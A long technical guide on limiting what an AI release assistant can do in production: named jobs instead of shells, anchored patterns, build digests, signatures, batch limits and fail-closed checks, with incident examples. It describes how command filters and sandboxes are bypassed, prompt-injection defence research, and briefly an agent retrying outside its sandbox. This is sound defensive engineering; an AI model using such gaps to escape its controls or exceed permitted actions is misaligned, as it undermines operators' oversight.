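Filtering shell commands is difficult partly because a shell rewrites each command before running it. It replaces variables with their values, expands wildcards into lists of file names, removes quotation marks and splits the result into words. The filter checks the text before these changes, but the operating system runs the result. To judge the command correctly, the filter would have to repeat each step exactly as the shell does, with the same variables and files. Any difference could let a forbidden command through, and shells have accumulated so many features over fifty years that differences are likely.

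Filters can fail even without a shell. Sudo lets Unix users run specified commands with superuser privileges, following rules in a file called sudoers. The sudoers manual published by Arch Linux warns that sudo joins a command's arguments into one string before comparing them with a rule, so a wildcard meant to match the end of one file name also matches a space and a second file name. In the manual's example, a rule meant to let operators read some log files also lets them read the protected file that stores password data.

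Sudo (2022) likewise warned that simple wildcards can easily give users more permissions than intended. Version 1.9.10 added regular expressions, which describe patterns more precisely and can exclude spaces. But the announcement also cautions that an administrator may not understand a regular expression the day after writing it. For anything that isn't trivial, the manual suggests processing the arguments in a script outside the rules, which is already close to writing a job.

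Rules that permit everything except a few dangerous programs work less well. Sudo's maintainers consider them generally ineffective because the same program can exist under another name, and describe them as advisory at best.

Once sudo has started a permitted program, that program can use its privileges for anything, including starting other programs. Many editors, mail programs and pagers (programs that show long text one screen at a time) let the user run commands from inside them. So many programs allow this that, according to the sudo manual, restricting users to the ones that don't is often unworkable.

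Sudo can try to intercept each new program and check it against the rules, using one of two methods. The first overrides the library functions that programs use to start other programs, so it misses programs that don't load shared libraries. The second traces the program through the Linux kernel, which prevents debuggers from working. Neither method can intercept a shell's built-in commands or stop someone from reading and writing sensitive files inside a shell. An administrator can also forbid a program from starting others, but a program running as the superuser can still overwrite files.

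Sudo handles text editing more cleverly. It gives the user a temporary copy of the file, runs the editor with only the user's own rights, and then copies the result back. The editor, which is complicated, gets no extra privileges, and the privileged step is small. OpenSSH's monitor uses the same division of work.

These gaps also affect the log. By default, sudo records both successful and unsuccessful attempts to run a command (Sudo, 2025). If a permitted editor then starts another program, sudo logs only the editor unless the administrator turns on a further option, which relies on the same interception and misses the same cases.

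A flaw in Git, the version control system, shows how a small gap can defeat a restricted interface. Git-shell is a login program for servers that is supposed to let people fetch and push code over SSH and run nothing else. Nieder (2017), on Git's mailing list, discussed a flaw that let such a user open an interactive pager on the server. Git-shell had the right list of programs, but it could pass on a repository name that a permitted program interpreted as an option. The flaw affected every version from 1.6.1 until the repair. According to the Git project, the repaired versions reject any repository name that begins with a dash. Servers that ran git-shell behind Gitolite, a separate access-control program, were not vulnerable.

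Settings outside a command can also change what it does, even when the text that runs is exactly what the filter approved. A program inherits environment variables from the process that started it, and these can determine where it looks for other programs, which libraries it loads or which pager it opens. Its current directory and configuration files can matter as much.

By default, sudo starts each command in a new, minimal environment and carries over only permitted variables. An administrator can instead have sudo remove only the variables on a list. Sudo's documentation recommends the default because no list can block every dangerous variable.

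AI coding agents face all these difficulties too. Cursor's *Agent Security* describes the company's controls on terminal commands, which range from a simple allowlist to review by a model, as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". *GuardFall*, a 2026 survey by the security vendor Adversa AI, reports that ten of eleven open-source agents left the path to the shell exploitable in one of four ways.

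### How a runner should start a program

Most deployment jobs do eventually start a program, and the runner can do this without any command text. It can ask the operating system to start one particular program with a list of separate arguments. In Python, a job that deploys the search service to staging might look like this:

```python
import subprocess

BUILDS = {"b21", "b22", "b23", "b24", "b25"}

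def deploy_search_staging(build):
    if build not in BUILDS:
        raise ValueError("unknown build")
    subprocess.run(
        ["/opt/deploy/bin/deploy", "search", "staging", build],
        shell=False,
        env={"PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin"},
        cwd="/opt/deploy",
        timeout=600,
        check=True,
    )
```

No shell is involved, so nothing rewrites the values between the check and the program starting. A space or quotation mark in a build name would be an ordinary character, though the name check would reject it anyway.

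Specifying the program's full path prevents the operating system from running a program with the same name from another directory. This protects the runner only if the assistant can't write to the program's own directory. Sudo can also compare a program's hash with an expected value before running it, but according to sudo's manual, a user who can write to the file may be able to replace it just after the check.

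Passing arguments separately keeps one value from turning into two, but a program can still read a value as an option, which was the flaw in git-shell. The code above avoids this by accepting only five known names, none of which begins with a dash. A job that must accept names nobody can list in advance needs a stricter format for them.

The code also sets the environment and the current directory itself. The program receives one environment variable and none of those the runner inherited. If the deployment program needs a credential, the runner can add it explicitly, so a reviewer can see which jobs receive it.

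The deployment program may still have flaws, or start other programs that do, so the runner should put it in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. A sandbox restricts what a program does, regardless of how its command was written. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a sandbox for coding agents in which, by default, a command can read and write files in the project but can't write to certain protected settings or freely contact the network. If the sandbox causes a command to fail, the agent can run it again outside the sandbox after a model has reviewed it. This is a reasonable convenience on a programmer's laptop, but a deployment runner should report the failure and stop, because an automatic retry with fewer restrictions is close to the overeager behaviour that Anthropic found in its own agents.

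### What command lists are good for

Command lists are still useful for reducing interruptions. A coding agent may run a project's tests fifty times a day, and a person who has to approve each run will soon approve everything without reading it. Cursor recommends its allowlist mode to people who want predictable behaviour with a small set of trusted, repeated actions. A list of exact commands for running the tests and formatting the code suits this use well.

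Lists also catch accidents. An agent that has confused staging with production isn't trying to disguise its command, so a simple rule will often stop it. Cursor has a separate protection that prevents its agent from deleting files automatically, which probably saves some people's work even though a filter can't recognize every way to delete a file.

Engineers can also use the list of refused commands to design jobs. If an agent asked eleven times last month to restart the search service on staging, a job that does this is worth adding.

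All these uses make sense only if getting past the list would do tolerable damage. An agent that ran the wrong command might waste an hour of someone's time on a machine with no deployment credentials and nothing valuable on it, but on the runner it could take down the payments service.

### Job templates in AWX

A company that wants named jobs can use existing software instead of writing its own service. AWX, for example, is an open-source web application for running Ansible. Ansible carries out a written list of steps, called a playbook, on many machines. An administrator creates a job template, which combines a playbook with the machines it applies to and the credentials it needs. A caller can then launch the template by name through AWX's API, and AWX supplies the credentials.

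How narrow a template is depends on its settings, because an administrator can let the caller change parts of it at launch. AWX's *Launch-time Configurations / Prompting* lists these parts, which include the credentials, the limit on which machines the job touches, and the source code branch. A caller who can choose the branch can choose which version of the playbook runs, which is the same problem as with refs in GitHub's system.

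The setting for variables is the broadest. If the administrator turns it on, the caller can supply any extra variable. Ansible's *Job Templates* states that extra variables take precedence over values set anywhere else. A caller could replace a value the playbook's writer thought was fixed, such as the deployment server's address. A template called deploy-search-staging might then deploy to production, and the name in the log would be misleading.

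The narrow alternative is a survey, a list of questions that the administrator attaches to the template. If the template has a survey and the general setting is off, AWX accepts variables only for the survey's questions. The company's template for the search service would have one question for the environment and one for the build, each with a fixed list of choices, and the caller could not change anything else.

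Ansible Tower, a commercial version of the same software, set a safe default when it added many of these options in version 3.0. According to Ansible, templates from the previous version arrived with all the new options switched off, so existing jobs stayed as narrow as before until an administrator enabled an option.

Automation controller, the commercial product that Red Hat builds from AWX, also produces a useful record of each run. Red Hat's *Set extra variables in job templates* explains that the system adds its own variables, including a job number and how the run started, and that nobody can override them. A run can be launched or relaunched by a person, or started by a schedule, another job or a request from a machine. The company has to check what callers can set in each of these cases, not only when the assistant uses the API.

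Rundeck jobs and AWS Systems Manager documents are similar units in other products. In any of them, a reviewer should find out which values the caller can set and where each value ends up. A job that runs whatever it receives in a "script" argument lets the caller run any command, just as an open shell would, although it keeps a better log.

### A rule for choosing

The company should choose an interface based on what the component has to do, and use named jobs or fixed commands for every operation that changes production. Fixed commands are enough when there are a handful of operations, one caller and an SSH server already in place. Named jobs become worth setting up at perhaps a dozen operations, or sooner if callers need different permissions or some requests need a person's approval. The release assistant needs approval for production from the beginning, so the company should probably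 choose named jobs even though eight SSH keys would cover its deployments.

Some work can't be listed in advance. An agent investigating an unfamiliar fault may need to search logs and try things in an unpredictable order. For that, the company can give it a sandboxed shell on a separate machine, with copies of the relevant data and no deployment credentials. A command list is a reasonable addition there. When the agent needs to change production, it can request a job. If no suitable job exists, an engineer can do the work by hand, perhaps through something like the Tool Proxy, and decide afterwards whether to add a job for it.

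## Define each job

A job takes something engineers already do and fixes every part of it except a few values. To find candidates, the company can look at what its engineers did to the four services over the last few months, which is more reliable than asking them what they might need. Suppose the record comes down to five kinds of work:

| What engineers did | Job | What the runner works out for itself |
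|---|---|---|
| Put a tested build on staging or production | deploy | Which servers to change, and whether the build has approval |
| Went back to the previous build after a bad release | rollback | Which build ran before |
| Restarted a service that had stopped responding | restart | Which servers to restart, and on which build |
| Read logs and test results | None | Nothing, because the assistant has a read-only token |
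| Changed a setting to see whether it helped | None | Nothing, because an engineer does this by hand |

The company leaves settings out of the list of allowed jobs because a job that could change any setting could also switch off the fraud checks in payments. If engineers change the same harmless setting every week, they can add a job that changes only that setting.

KodeKloud's *Least Privilege for AI Agents, Securing kubectl, Terraform, and Cloud CLIs*, a guide from an engineer-training company, offers a good test for this step, which is whether every argument is a value rather than an instruction. Anyone about to write a tool called "execute", "run" or "query" should stop and list the three or four things the agent needs to do.

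The guide's example is a tool for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. The tool can only restart programs, and it checks each program's namespace (a named section of the cluster) against an allowlist. It accepts any program name within an allowed namespace, so a runner should also check the name.

### Three jobs as a schema

The jobs fit in a short schema, which declares what a request may contain:

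```yaml
arguments:
  service:
    one_of: [storefront, payments, accounts, search]
  environment:
    one_of: [staging, production]
  build:
    type: sha256 digest
    one_of: approved builds of that service

jobs:
  deploy:   [service, environment, build]
  rollback: [service, environment]
  restart:  [service, environment]
```

A request to put a build of search on staging looks like this, with the digest shortened:

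```json
{"job": "deploy", "service": "search", "environment": "staging", "build": "sha256:9f2c..."}
```

Rollback takes no build argument. The runner keeps its own deployment history and returns the service to the last build that ran there before the current one, if that build is still approved. If the runner recorded a rollback as just another deployment, a second rollback would bring back the bad build. One way to prevent this is to have the runner mark a build as unsuitable for that copy of the service once somebody has rolled it back.

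The schema also leaves out anything the assistant shouldn't decide, such as whether a request needs an engineer's approval. rfxn's *Action Tiers & Safety Gates* describes a similar rule in Blacklight, a tool in which an AI agent proposes ways to defend and clean up a web server. The agent labels each step as automatic, suggested or destructive, but the runner has its own table of operations, which lists every "clean" operation as destructive whatever the agent's label. These operations need an operator's explicit agreement. Where it can, the tool also uses a version that an operator can undo, such as moving a suspect file into quarantine instead of deleting it.

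### Fixed values, matched whole

An argument limited to a list of exact values is the easiest kind to check and review. AWS Systems Manager, a product for running jobs on many servers, supports such lists. According to AWS's *Data elements and parameters*, a job does not start if the caller supplies a value that isn't on the list. The job's author can also restrict values with a regular expression. Systems Manager checks the value against the expression when it receives the request and again on the server before it runs the job. The two checks use regular expression libraries with slightly different syntax, so an author should keep expressions simple.

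Four service names can be listed in full, so they don't need a pattern. Patterns suit values that nobody can list beforehand, such as server identifiers, but they are easy to get wrong. Many regular expression functions accept a match anywhere in a value, so the pattern `search` also accepts `research-archive`. The author has to add anchors to mark the start and end of the value, as in `^search$`. GitHub's *Missing regular expression anchor*, which documents a check for this fault, warns that malicious input can pass an unanchored pattern by including permitted text in an unexpected place.

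Anchors can also go wrong. SonarSource, which makes software that checks code, points out that they take precedence over the `|` that separates alternatives. The two patterns below look nearly the same:

```text
^storefront|payments|accounts|search$
^(?:storefront|payments|accounts|search)$
```

The first pattern accepts anything that starts with "storefront", contains "payments" or "accounts", or ends with "search". The second groups the alternatives before anchoring them, so it accepts only the four names. In Ruby, `^` and `$` mark the start and end of a line, so a value with several lines can pass if one line is acceptable. GitHub's *Badly anchored regular expression* recommends `\A` and `\z`, which mark the start and end of the whole value. Python's `fullmatch` function accepts a value only if the pattern matches all of it.

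### The AWS CodeBuild filters

AWS left the regular-expression anchors out of webhook filters in some of its own projects. When somebody proposes a change on GitHub, GitHub can send a webhook, an automatic message about the event, that causes AWS's build service, CodeBuild, to start a build. This is risky for a public project because the build may run a stranger's code close to the project's credentials. Project owners can therefore filter webhooks by the account number of the person who caused the event. AWS treats that filter as a regular expression, not as a plain list of numbers.

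In four projects, the filter meant to admit a few trusted accounts had no anchors, so it also admitted any account whose number contained a trusted one. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), a bulletin dated 15 January, lists the repositories as aws-sdk-js-v3, aws-lc, amazon-corretto-crypto-provider and awslabs/open-data-registry. An account that passed the filter could then gain administrative permissions over them. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, showed that they could commit code to one of the repositories and promptly told AWS. InfoQ's *Two Missing Characters* (2026) is named after the missing anchors.

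AWS fixed the filters within 48 hours of the first report. It also replaced credentials, added protection for build processes that hold tokens in memory, and audited its other open-source repositories for the same mistake. It concluded from its logs that nobody else had used the flaw. The researchers had not put harmful code into the repositories, and AWS reported no effect on customers.

AWS calls this a misconfiguration of particular projects, not a fault in CodeBuild. That is fair, but the mistake would not have been possible if the filter had taken a list of exact account numbers instead of a pattern that needs anchors. A reviewer could easily have missed the missing anchors because the filters contained the right account numbers.

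### A digest in place of a name

The build argument is a digest because a name can later refer to a different build. Suppose the assistant could ask for the `release` branch of search. The runner could confirm that the branch had passed its tests, then deploy an untested change that an engineer added after the check. A web address has the same weakness, because whoever controls the site can replace the file. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

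The build system calculates a SHA-256 digest of each build, usually written as 64 characters. Changing any part of the build changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different build with the same digest. The runner can therefore calculate the digest of each file it receives and refuse the file if the digests don't match.

This check has to cover the copy that will run. If the runner checks one download and then has 40 servers fetch their own, the servers' copies are unchecked, so each server should calculate the digest of its own copy.

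Systems Manager similarly lets the author of a job record the SHA-256 digest of each attached script. KodeKloud describes another version for Terraform, a program that sets up servers and databases from written descriptions. An agent with read-only access saves a plan to a file, a person reviews and approves it, and a process with a different identity applies that same file.

A build's digest doesn't cover settings stored outside the build, and the same build can behave very differently with different settings. Settings should be part of the build or have their own digest. An engineer asked to approve a 64-character digest will probably read only the first four characters, so the runner should look up the build's familiar name in its own records and show it beside the digest, for example "b24 of search, built on Tuesday".

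### No text for a later program to interpret

None of the three jobs has a free-text argument. The company might want to add one for the deployment reason, so that the log shows why the assistant acted. The runner would ignore this text, but it could end up in a chat message, on a web page of recent deployments or in the input of another AI agent that summarizes the log. The chat program, browser or agent might then interpret part of it as an instruction. The company can instead offer a short list of reasons, such as "tests passed" or "errors increased", and leave the longer explanation in the assistant's own log.

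Almost any text can cause this problem, even a folder name, which a programmer could easily think of as a harmless label. AWS's *CVE-2026-0830* (2026) describes a flaw in Kiro, the company's AI programming environment, in which specially written folder names could lead to unintended commands. AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.6.18.

If a job must accept free text, the runner should pass it on as data. AWS's *Systems Manager Run Command now supports interpolating parameters into environment variables* (2025) announced an option to put a value in an environment variable and treat it as a literal string, instead of inserting it into the text of a command. This makes accidents less likely, but a later command can still misuse the value. AWS's *Troubleshooting parameter handling issues* lists command injection that persists with the option switched on, and advises escaping values properly. A job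 that accepts only one of four service names doesn't need this escaping.

### Targets the runner looks up

The assistant names a service and an environment but never a server, and the runner looks up the servers in the company's inventory. If the assistant could supply an address, a mistake could put a build of the search service on a payments server. A deceived assistant could send the runner to a machine outside the company, and the runner might present its credentials there.

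Administrators can attach labels called tags to servers. AWS's *Run commands at scale* explains that Systems Manager can look for every server with the specified tags and try to run a command on all of them. If a runner works this way, the tags become part of each job's definition, since anyone who can relabel a payments server as a search server can change what "restart search" does. The company should guard the tags as carefully as the list of jobs. The runner could also pause for confirmation if a service that had 40 servers yesterday has 400 today.

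### Counting the possible requests

With every argument drawn from a list, the company can count what the assistant is able to request:

| Job | Choices | Staging | Production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deploy | 4 services × 2 environments × 5 builds | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| rollback | 4 services × 2 environments | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| restart | 4 services × 2 environments | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| All jobs | | 28 | 28 | 56 |

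An engineer can read through 56 requests in one sitting and consider what each would do if it ran at the worst possible moment. Half affect only staging, so the other 28 deserve most of the attention.

Some requests have the same outcome. If each copy is running one of its five approved builds, eight of the 40 deployments would reinstall the current build, which amounts to a restart. Each rollback has the same result as deploying the previous build, provided that build is still on the list. The distinct outcomes are therefore 32 changes of build and eight restarts.

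A reviewer can also use the count to see how much a new argument would expand what the assistant can request. If deploy let the assistant choose one of three regions, it could request 120 different deployments instead of 40. If restart accepted any number of servers from 1 to 40, it could request 320 different restarts. A free-text field would make the total too large to be useful to a reviewer.

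However, it covers only single requests. Some sequences of requests do harm that no single request would, such as restarting the same service every minute. There are about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> possible sequences of ten requests (56<sup>10</sup>), which is too many to review, so the runner has to limit the rate of requests.

The figure of 56 is informative only if each job's behavior matches its name. The restart job is probably the easiest to get wrong. If servers fetch the build labeled "latest" each time they start, restarting them can deploy a build that nobody listed. The runner should restart a service on the digest that the service is already running.

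A job can also take its instructions from outside its definition. AWS's documentation for Systems Manager includes a sample job that runs whatever commands it finds in a stored parameter. Anyone who can edit that parameter can change what the job does without touching its definition. A deployment can also contain a hidden second operation, because many builds change the structure of stored data when they first start. A later rollback restores the old program but leaves the data in its new form. The company could make such changes a separate job, or approve only builds that leave the data in a form the previous build can still use.

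A job's permissions may be wider than its name suggests. In KodeKloud's example, the identity that performs restarts can act on only two named programs. But Kubernetes has no separate permission for restarting, so this identity needs "patch", which lets it modify those programs and replace their builds. That is acceptable while only the job's code can use the identity, but if the assistant obtained the identity's credential, it could deploy.

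### Limits on batches and pace

Even a permitted request can do less damage if the runner carries it out gradually. Suppose the production copy of search has 40 servers. Restarting them all at once would stop search for every customer. If the runner restarts 10% of them at a time and starts one batch every ten minutes, each batch has four servers, and a harmful restart spreads like this:

| Minutes since the start | Servers restarted without a health check | Servers restarted if a check stops after the first bad batch |
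|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 30 | 16 | 4 |
| 50 | 24 | 4 |
| 90 | 40 | 4 |

Six batches start in the first hour and reach 24 servers, more than half the service. Somebody will probably notice before then. The health check limits the damage much more effectively, because the runner tests the first four servers and stops if they are unhealthy.

AWS's *Control automations at scale* describes two limits in Systems Manager, concurrency and an error threshold. Concurrency is the number or percentage of servers that may run a job at once. Systems Manager starts with one server, waits for it to finish, sends the job to two more, and keeps expanding until it reaches the limit. The error threshold is the number of failures allowed before Systems Manager stops sending the job to more servers. With a threshold of zero, it stops after the first failure.

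Servers that have already started are allowed to finish, so if four are running at once and one fails, the other three can still fail too. Staying strictly within the threshold requires processing one server at a time. The threshold is also worth testing, because AWS's examples treat numbers and percentages differently. A threshold of 3 stops the job at the fourth failure, but a threshold of 10% on 50 servers, which is five, stops it at the fifth failure rather than the sixth.

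Defaults also differ. AWS's *maxConcurrency* gives a default of 50 servers at a time for commands, which is no limit for a service with 40. AWS's *SsmControls* gives a default of 10% for automatic repairs in AWS Config, a service that checks resources against a company's rules. An engineer who knew only the second default could restart every search server at once.

The ten-minute interval has to be a separate rule from the concurrency limit. If a restart takes 30 seconds, a runner that restarts four servers at a time will get through all 40 in five minutes. The company also has to decide what counts as a failure. A restart command can finish normally and leave the server unable to answer requests, so the job should include the health check as a step that can make the job fail.

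The four-server figure applies only to harm that the check detects within ten minutes. A payments build that charges people twice may pass any test of whether the servers respond, so it would be worth comparing the number of charges with the number of orders.

The limits should apply to all requests combined. If each service has 40 production servers and the assistant restarts all four services at once, 96 of the 160 servers restart in the first hour. Even with health checks, the first batches could take down 16 servers. If only one batch can restart every ten minutes across all of production, and a failed check stops all restarts, the figures return to 24 servers restarted in the first hour and four taken down by the first batch.

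Under these rules, the tenth batch of a single deployment starts after 90 minutes, a long wait for an urgent security fix. The company could allow larger batches for rollbacks, since the previous build has already run on those servers. But that would also speed up a rollback to a flawed build prompted by a customer's false claim of being charged twice.

### Choosing from fixed actions

Researchers working on prompt injection have arrived at similar designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, the simplest of which is the action-selector pattern. A person makes a request in ordinary language, a model translates it into one or more actions from a fixed list, and software carries them out without returning the results to the model. An action can be a template with a few blanks for the model to fill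 in, which is very close to a job.

The fixed list limits what the model can do. Because the model never sees the results of its actions, instructions planted in a file or web page can't affect which action it chooses. It can still choose the wrong action if the person's own request contains an attack, perhaps because they pasted in text from elsewhere.

This protection greatly reduces flexibility. For example, an assistant that organizes files on someone's computer is safe from the files' contents if it has only fixed commands and never looks inside the files. But it also mostly loses the ability to find "all tax-related PDF files", which is the reason to use a model for this. Whoever designs the commands then has to do most of the work. In another example, a customer service chatbot wrongly turns away reasonable requests that its developers didn't anticipate.

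The release assistant follows only part of the action-selector pattern. It chooses from a fixed set of jobs, but it first reads error reports and change descriptions, because without them it would have little basis for choosing. A pure action selector, which wouldn't read them, could save an engineer some typing by turning "put yesterday's search build on staging" into a request.

### Passing numbers and choices instead of text

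*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a quarantined agent, which reads untrusted material but can't take actions, and a privileged agent, which takes actions but never sees the material. The quarantined agent can pass the privileged agent only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list fixed in advance. Jacob and colleagues argue that none of these can carry an instruction, and they limit the length of any list of values so that nobody can use it to spell out a message.

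They tried this on three tasks. For a shopping agent, the quarantined agent reduced each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how favourable it was and one for how relevant. For a calendar agent, it reduced an email exchange to a list of time slots. For an agent that fixes bugs, it reduced the bug report to a category, an expected difficulty, and the numbers of the files and lines that looked suspicious. Another agent wrote three possible plans from that information. A judge that had seen the report then picked the best plan, but could reply only with that plan's number.

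| Task | Test set | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, protected agent | Successful attacks, ordinary agent | Successful attacks, protected agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 500 instructions | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 100 pairs of people | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 180 bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents lost no performance, presumably because a few numbers or time slots capture most of what matters in a review or an email about a meeting. The bug-fixing agent fixed 81 bugs instead of 123, about a third fewer. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of ordinary language in bug reports. They also had to test considerably to find a suitable set of values for that task, and running at least two agents adds overhead.

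Each task included only one attack text, so the zeros alone are weak evidence of resistance to a persistent attacker. The argument that a number can't carry an instruction is better evidence, but it doesn't cover false information. They accept that an attacker could still persuade the quarantined agent to pass on misleading values.

The release assistant could use the same arrangement. A quarantined model would read error reports and return the affected service, the kind of fault and the number of reports. The agent that requests jobs would then see "payments, wrong charge, 1" instead of a customer's alarming message. The claim might still be false, but a single report would influence the agent less in this form, and the agent could check it against the payment records.

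*Twin Agent* (2026) describes a looser version, in which the agent that reads untrusted material can send short hints to the one that acts. In tests, this design kept much of the original agent's usefulness and greatly reduced successful attacks, but it has no formal guarantee. That may be a good tradeoff for diagnosing a fault, where a sentence of explanation helps. A deployment request needs only a service, an environment and a digest, so the interface to the runner doesn't need to accept hints.

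### Bad builds and independent signatures

A well-formed request for an approved build can still do harm if the build is bad. The digest identifies the build exactly, but it doesn't show where the build came from or whether anyone tested it. The runner relies on the approved list for both, so anyone who can edit the list can deploy any build to production with a valid request.

Independent signing takes this power away from the list's editors. After a build passes its tests, a signing service signs a short statement containing the build's digest, its source code version and the name of the service it is for. The signing key is private and no other part of the system holds it. The runner checks the signature with the matching public key, so if somebody adds a malicious build to the list, the runner refuses it because it has no valid signature. The statement includes the service's name because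 a signed build of search could otherwise pass as a build of payments.

The signing service should have its own identity and machine, and take no requests from the release assistant. The company could also require one signature from the build system to confirm that the build came from reviewed source code, and another from the test system to confirm the test results. An attacker would then have to compromise both systems.

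A signer can still receive a build made from altered source code. AWS (2025) reported that an attacker had used a weakness in CodeBuild to extract an access token for the source code repositories of the AWS Toolkit for Visual Studio Code and the AWS SDK for .NET. If a stolen token lets an attacker change source code, the altered version may be built and signed even though neither the build system nor the signer is compromised. The signer should therefore confirm that engineers reviewed the exact source version used in the build. For payments, a second build system could repeat the build, and the signer could sign only if the two digests match. This works only if the same source always produces an identical build, which can take a lot of effort to arrange.

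Ordinary bugs can get through as well. A payments build that miscalculates a discount can have reviewed source code, good test results and two valid signatures. Once someone finds the fault, the company has to withdraw the build's approval. Signatures can also expire after, for example, 30 days, so that old builds lose their approval automatically. The same rules have to apply to rollbacks. There may be no approved build left, in which case an engineer will have to decide which known fault the company can tolerate overnight.

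## Refuse by default on every route

The list of jobs protects production only if the runner checks every request against it, including requests that don't come from the release assistant. The runner also needs a rule for when it can't complete the check, perhaps because a file is missing or another service is down. Failing closed means refusing the request, and failing open means allowing it. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, the runner refuses requests that aren't on the list. Failing closed extends this to requests it can't finish checking.

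### Finding the routes

A route is any path by which a request can reach the runner. To find them all, engineers can start from the deployment credentials and work backwards: which code uses the credentials, what can call that code, and what can start each caller. For the company's runner, they might end up with this:

| Route | What starts it | What goes wrong easily |
|---|---|---|
| API call | The release assistant sends a request | Engineers test only this route |
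| Queue | The runner picks up a request that was waiting | The approval has lapsed in the meantime |
| Webhook | The build system announces a new build | Anyone who can send the message can start a job |
| Retry | The runner tries a failed job again | The first attempt had already done part of the work |
| Schedule | A clock starts a nightly restart | Nobody is there to notice an odd result |
| Recovery | The runner resumes unfinished work after a crash | It carries on without checking again |
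| Console | An engineer presses a button | The console calls the deployment program directly |

One can test the list against the log. If the log shows a deployment last month from a source that isn't in the table, somebody has missed a route.

Cloudflare had a bad outage in February 2026 on a route it hadn't tested. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, which Cloudflare announces to other networks. Engineers wrote a scheduled task to remove old prefixes, which staff had been doing by hand. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the task was supposed to request only the prefixes awaiting deletion, but it left the field that selected them blank. The server ignored the blank field and returned every prefix, and the task began deleting them. By the time an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, it had withdrawn about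 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes. Full recovery took about five hours from the first withdrawal.

Cloudflare's engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would follow, but they hadn't tested the task making changes that no customer had requested. The task was part of a safety programme to replace risky manual work with automation.

### One check, just before the job runs

A single check in front of the code that uses the credentials covers all seven routes and any that engineers add later. If each route had its own check, engineers would have to keep all seven in agreement.

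When Google stopped letting engineers log in to machines with full privileges, it moved its controls into a small program on each machine. Google describes this program as checking who is asking, making the changes, and recording the requester, the parameters and the result. After that, nobody could install or modify a server without leaving a record, whichever tool they started from.

Google also has a central service that checks whether an action is safe at that moment. Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, date it to 2009. Before rebooting or decommissioning machines, an automated program sends the service the proposed action and its target. The service replies yes or no with a reason, and yes only if every relevant rule passes. Perot and Schulman found it easier to safeguard the shared automation than to fix everything that uses it.

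The runner should also make the check as late as possible and repeat it before each batch of a gradual deployment. If a deployment updates 40 servers, four every ten minutes, and an engineer withdraws the build's approval after 35 minutes, the runner will stop with the new build on 16 of them. Because the deployment is then incomplete, the runner should alert an engineer, who can decide whether to finish it or roll it back.

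In code, the check might look like this:

```python
ALLOW = object()

def handle(request):
    try:
        answer = check(request, deadline_seconds=10)
    except Exception:
        answer = "the check failed"
    if answer is not ALLOW:
        return refuse(request, answer)
    return run(request)
```

The `check` function returns `ALLOW` only after its last test has passed. If it crashes, runs out of time, or returns nothing, the job doesn't run. A programmer could easily write the condition so that the job runs unless the answer is "deny". The two versions behave identically until the check breaks, so ordinary tests rarely reveal the difference.

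### What to answer when something is missing

Engineers should decide these cases in advance, because otherwise the answer depends on whatever the programming language does with a missing value.

| Condition | Example | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown job | The assistant requests a job called "migrate" | Refuse, and log the name |
| Missing policy | The runner starts up and can't find its list of jobs | Refuse everything until it has a valid list |
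| Empty list | The inventory returns no servers for search | Refuse, and never read "none" as "all" |
| Unreadable argument | A build digest has 63 characters instead of 64 | Refuse, without trying to correct it |
| Unavailable approval service | The runner can't confirm that an engineer approved a payments deployment | Refuse for now, and mark the refusal as temporary |
| Timeout before the job starts | A check takes longer than ten seconds | Refuse, and mark the refusal as temporary |
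| Timeout after the job starts | The deployment program stops responding | Don't run it again until the runner has found out what each server is running |
| Repeated request | The same request arrives twice | Return the first result, without running the job again |
| Nobody present to answer a prompt | A nightly job reaches a question meant for a person | Refuse, and notify the engineer on call |

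Distinguishing temporary refusals from permanent ones is useful because an assistant that receives only "refused" may keep requesting a job that doesn't exist, or give up on one that would have worked five minutes later.

To recognize repeats, the runner needs a unique number on each request and must save that number before it starts the job. If a known number arrives with different arguments, the runner should refuse the request. Deploying the same digest twice leaves the same build running, so the operation is idempotent (a second run changes nothing further). A rollback isn't naturally idempotent, because the second run could go back one build too far. When Google automated the setup of new clusters, engineers paired each test with a repair script that was supposed to be safe to repeat every 15 minutes. Some of the scripts weren't, and an unreliable test followed by an unnecessary repair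 could leave a system in an inconsistent state.

Many programs ask for confirmation before doing something drastic, and some assume an answer if none arrives. These prompts are easy to overlook because the engineer who writes a job usually tries it at a keyboard, where they can answer. The engineer needs to find out what the program assumes, and should preferably run it in a mode that stops with an error instead of asking.

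### An empty list at Google

The best argument for the rule about empty lists is an incident in which Google erased the disks of a large part of its content delivery network, the servers that hold copies of popular material close to users. *Emergency Response*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes the incident. Engineers testing the automation that retires old server installations submitted two requests in a row to retire the same small installation. The first request failed. When the automation ran again, its query for the machines in the rack returned an empty result. The automation passed this result as a filter to the machine database, which applied no restriction and selected every machine of that kind in the world for erasure.

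The on-call engineers saw one small installation go offline, which looked routine, and sent its traffic elsewhere. Then alerts arrived from similar installations everywhere. The engineers switched off all the team's automation and, within an hour, had moved the traffic to the company's large installations, which used different management software and were unaffected. Users may have noticed slower responses. Engineers rebuilt the first installation within three hours and most of the capacity within three days, but the last machines took a month or two. Perot and Schulman describe what is probably the same incident slightly differently. In their version, an engineer was trying to erase one rack by hand, and the manual cleanup took two days.

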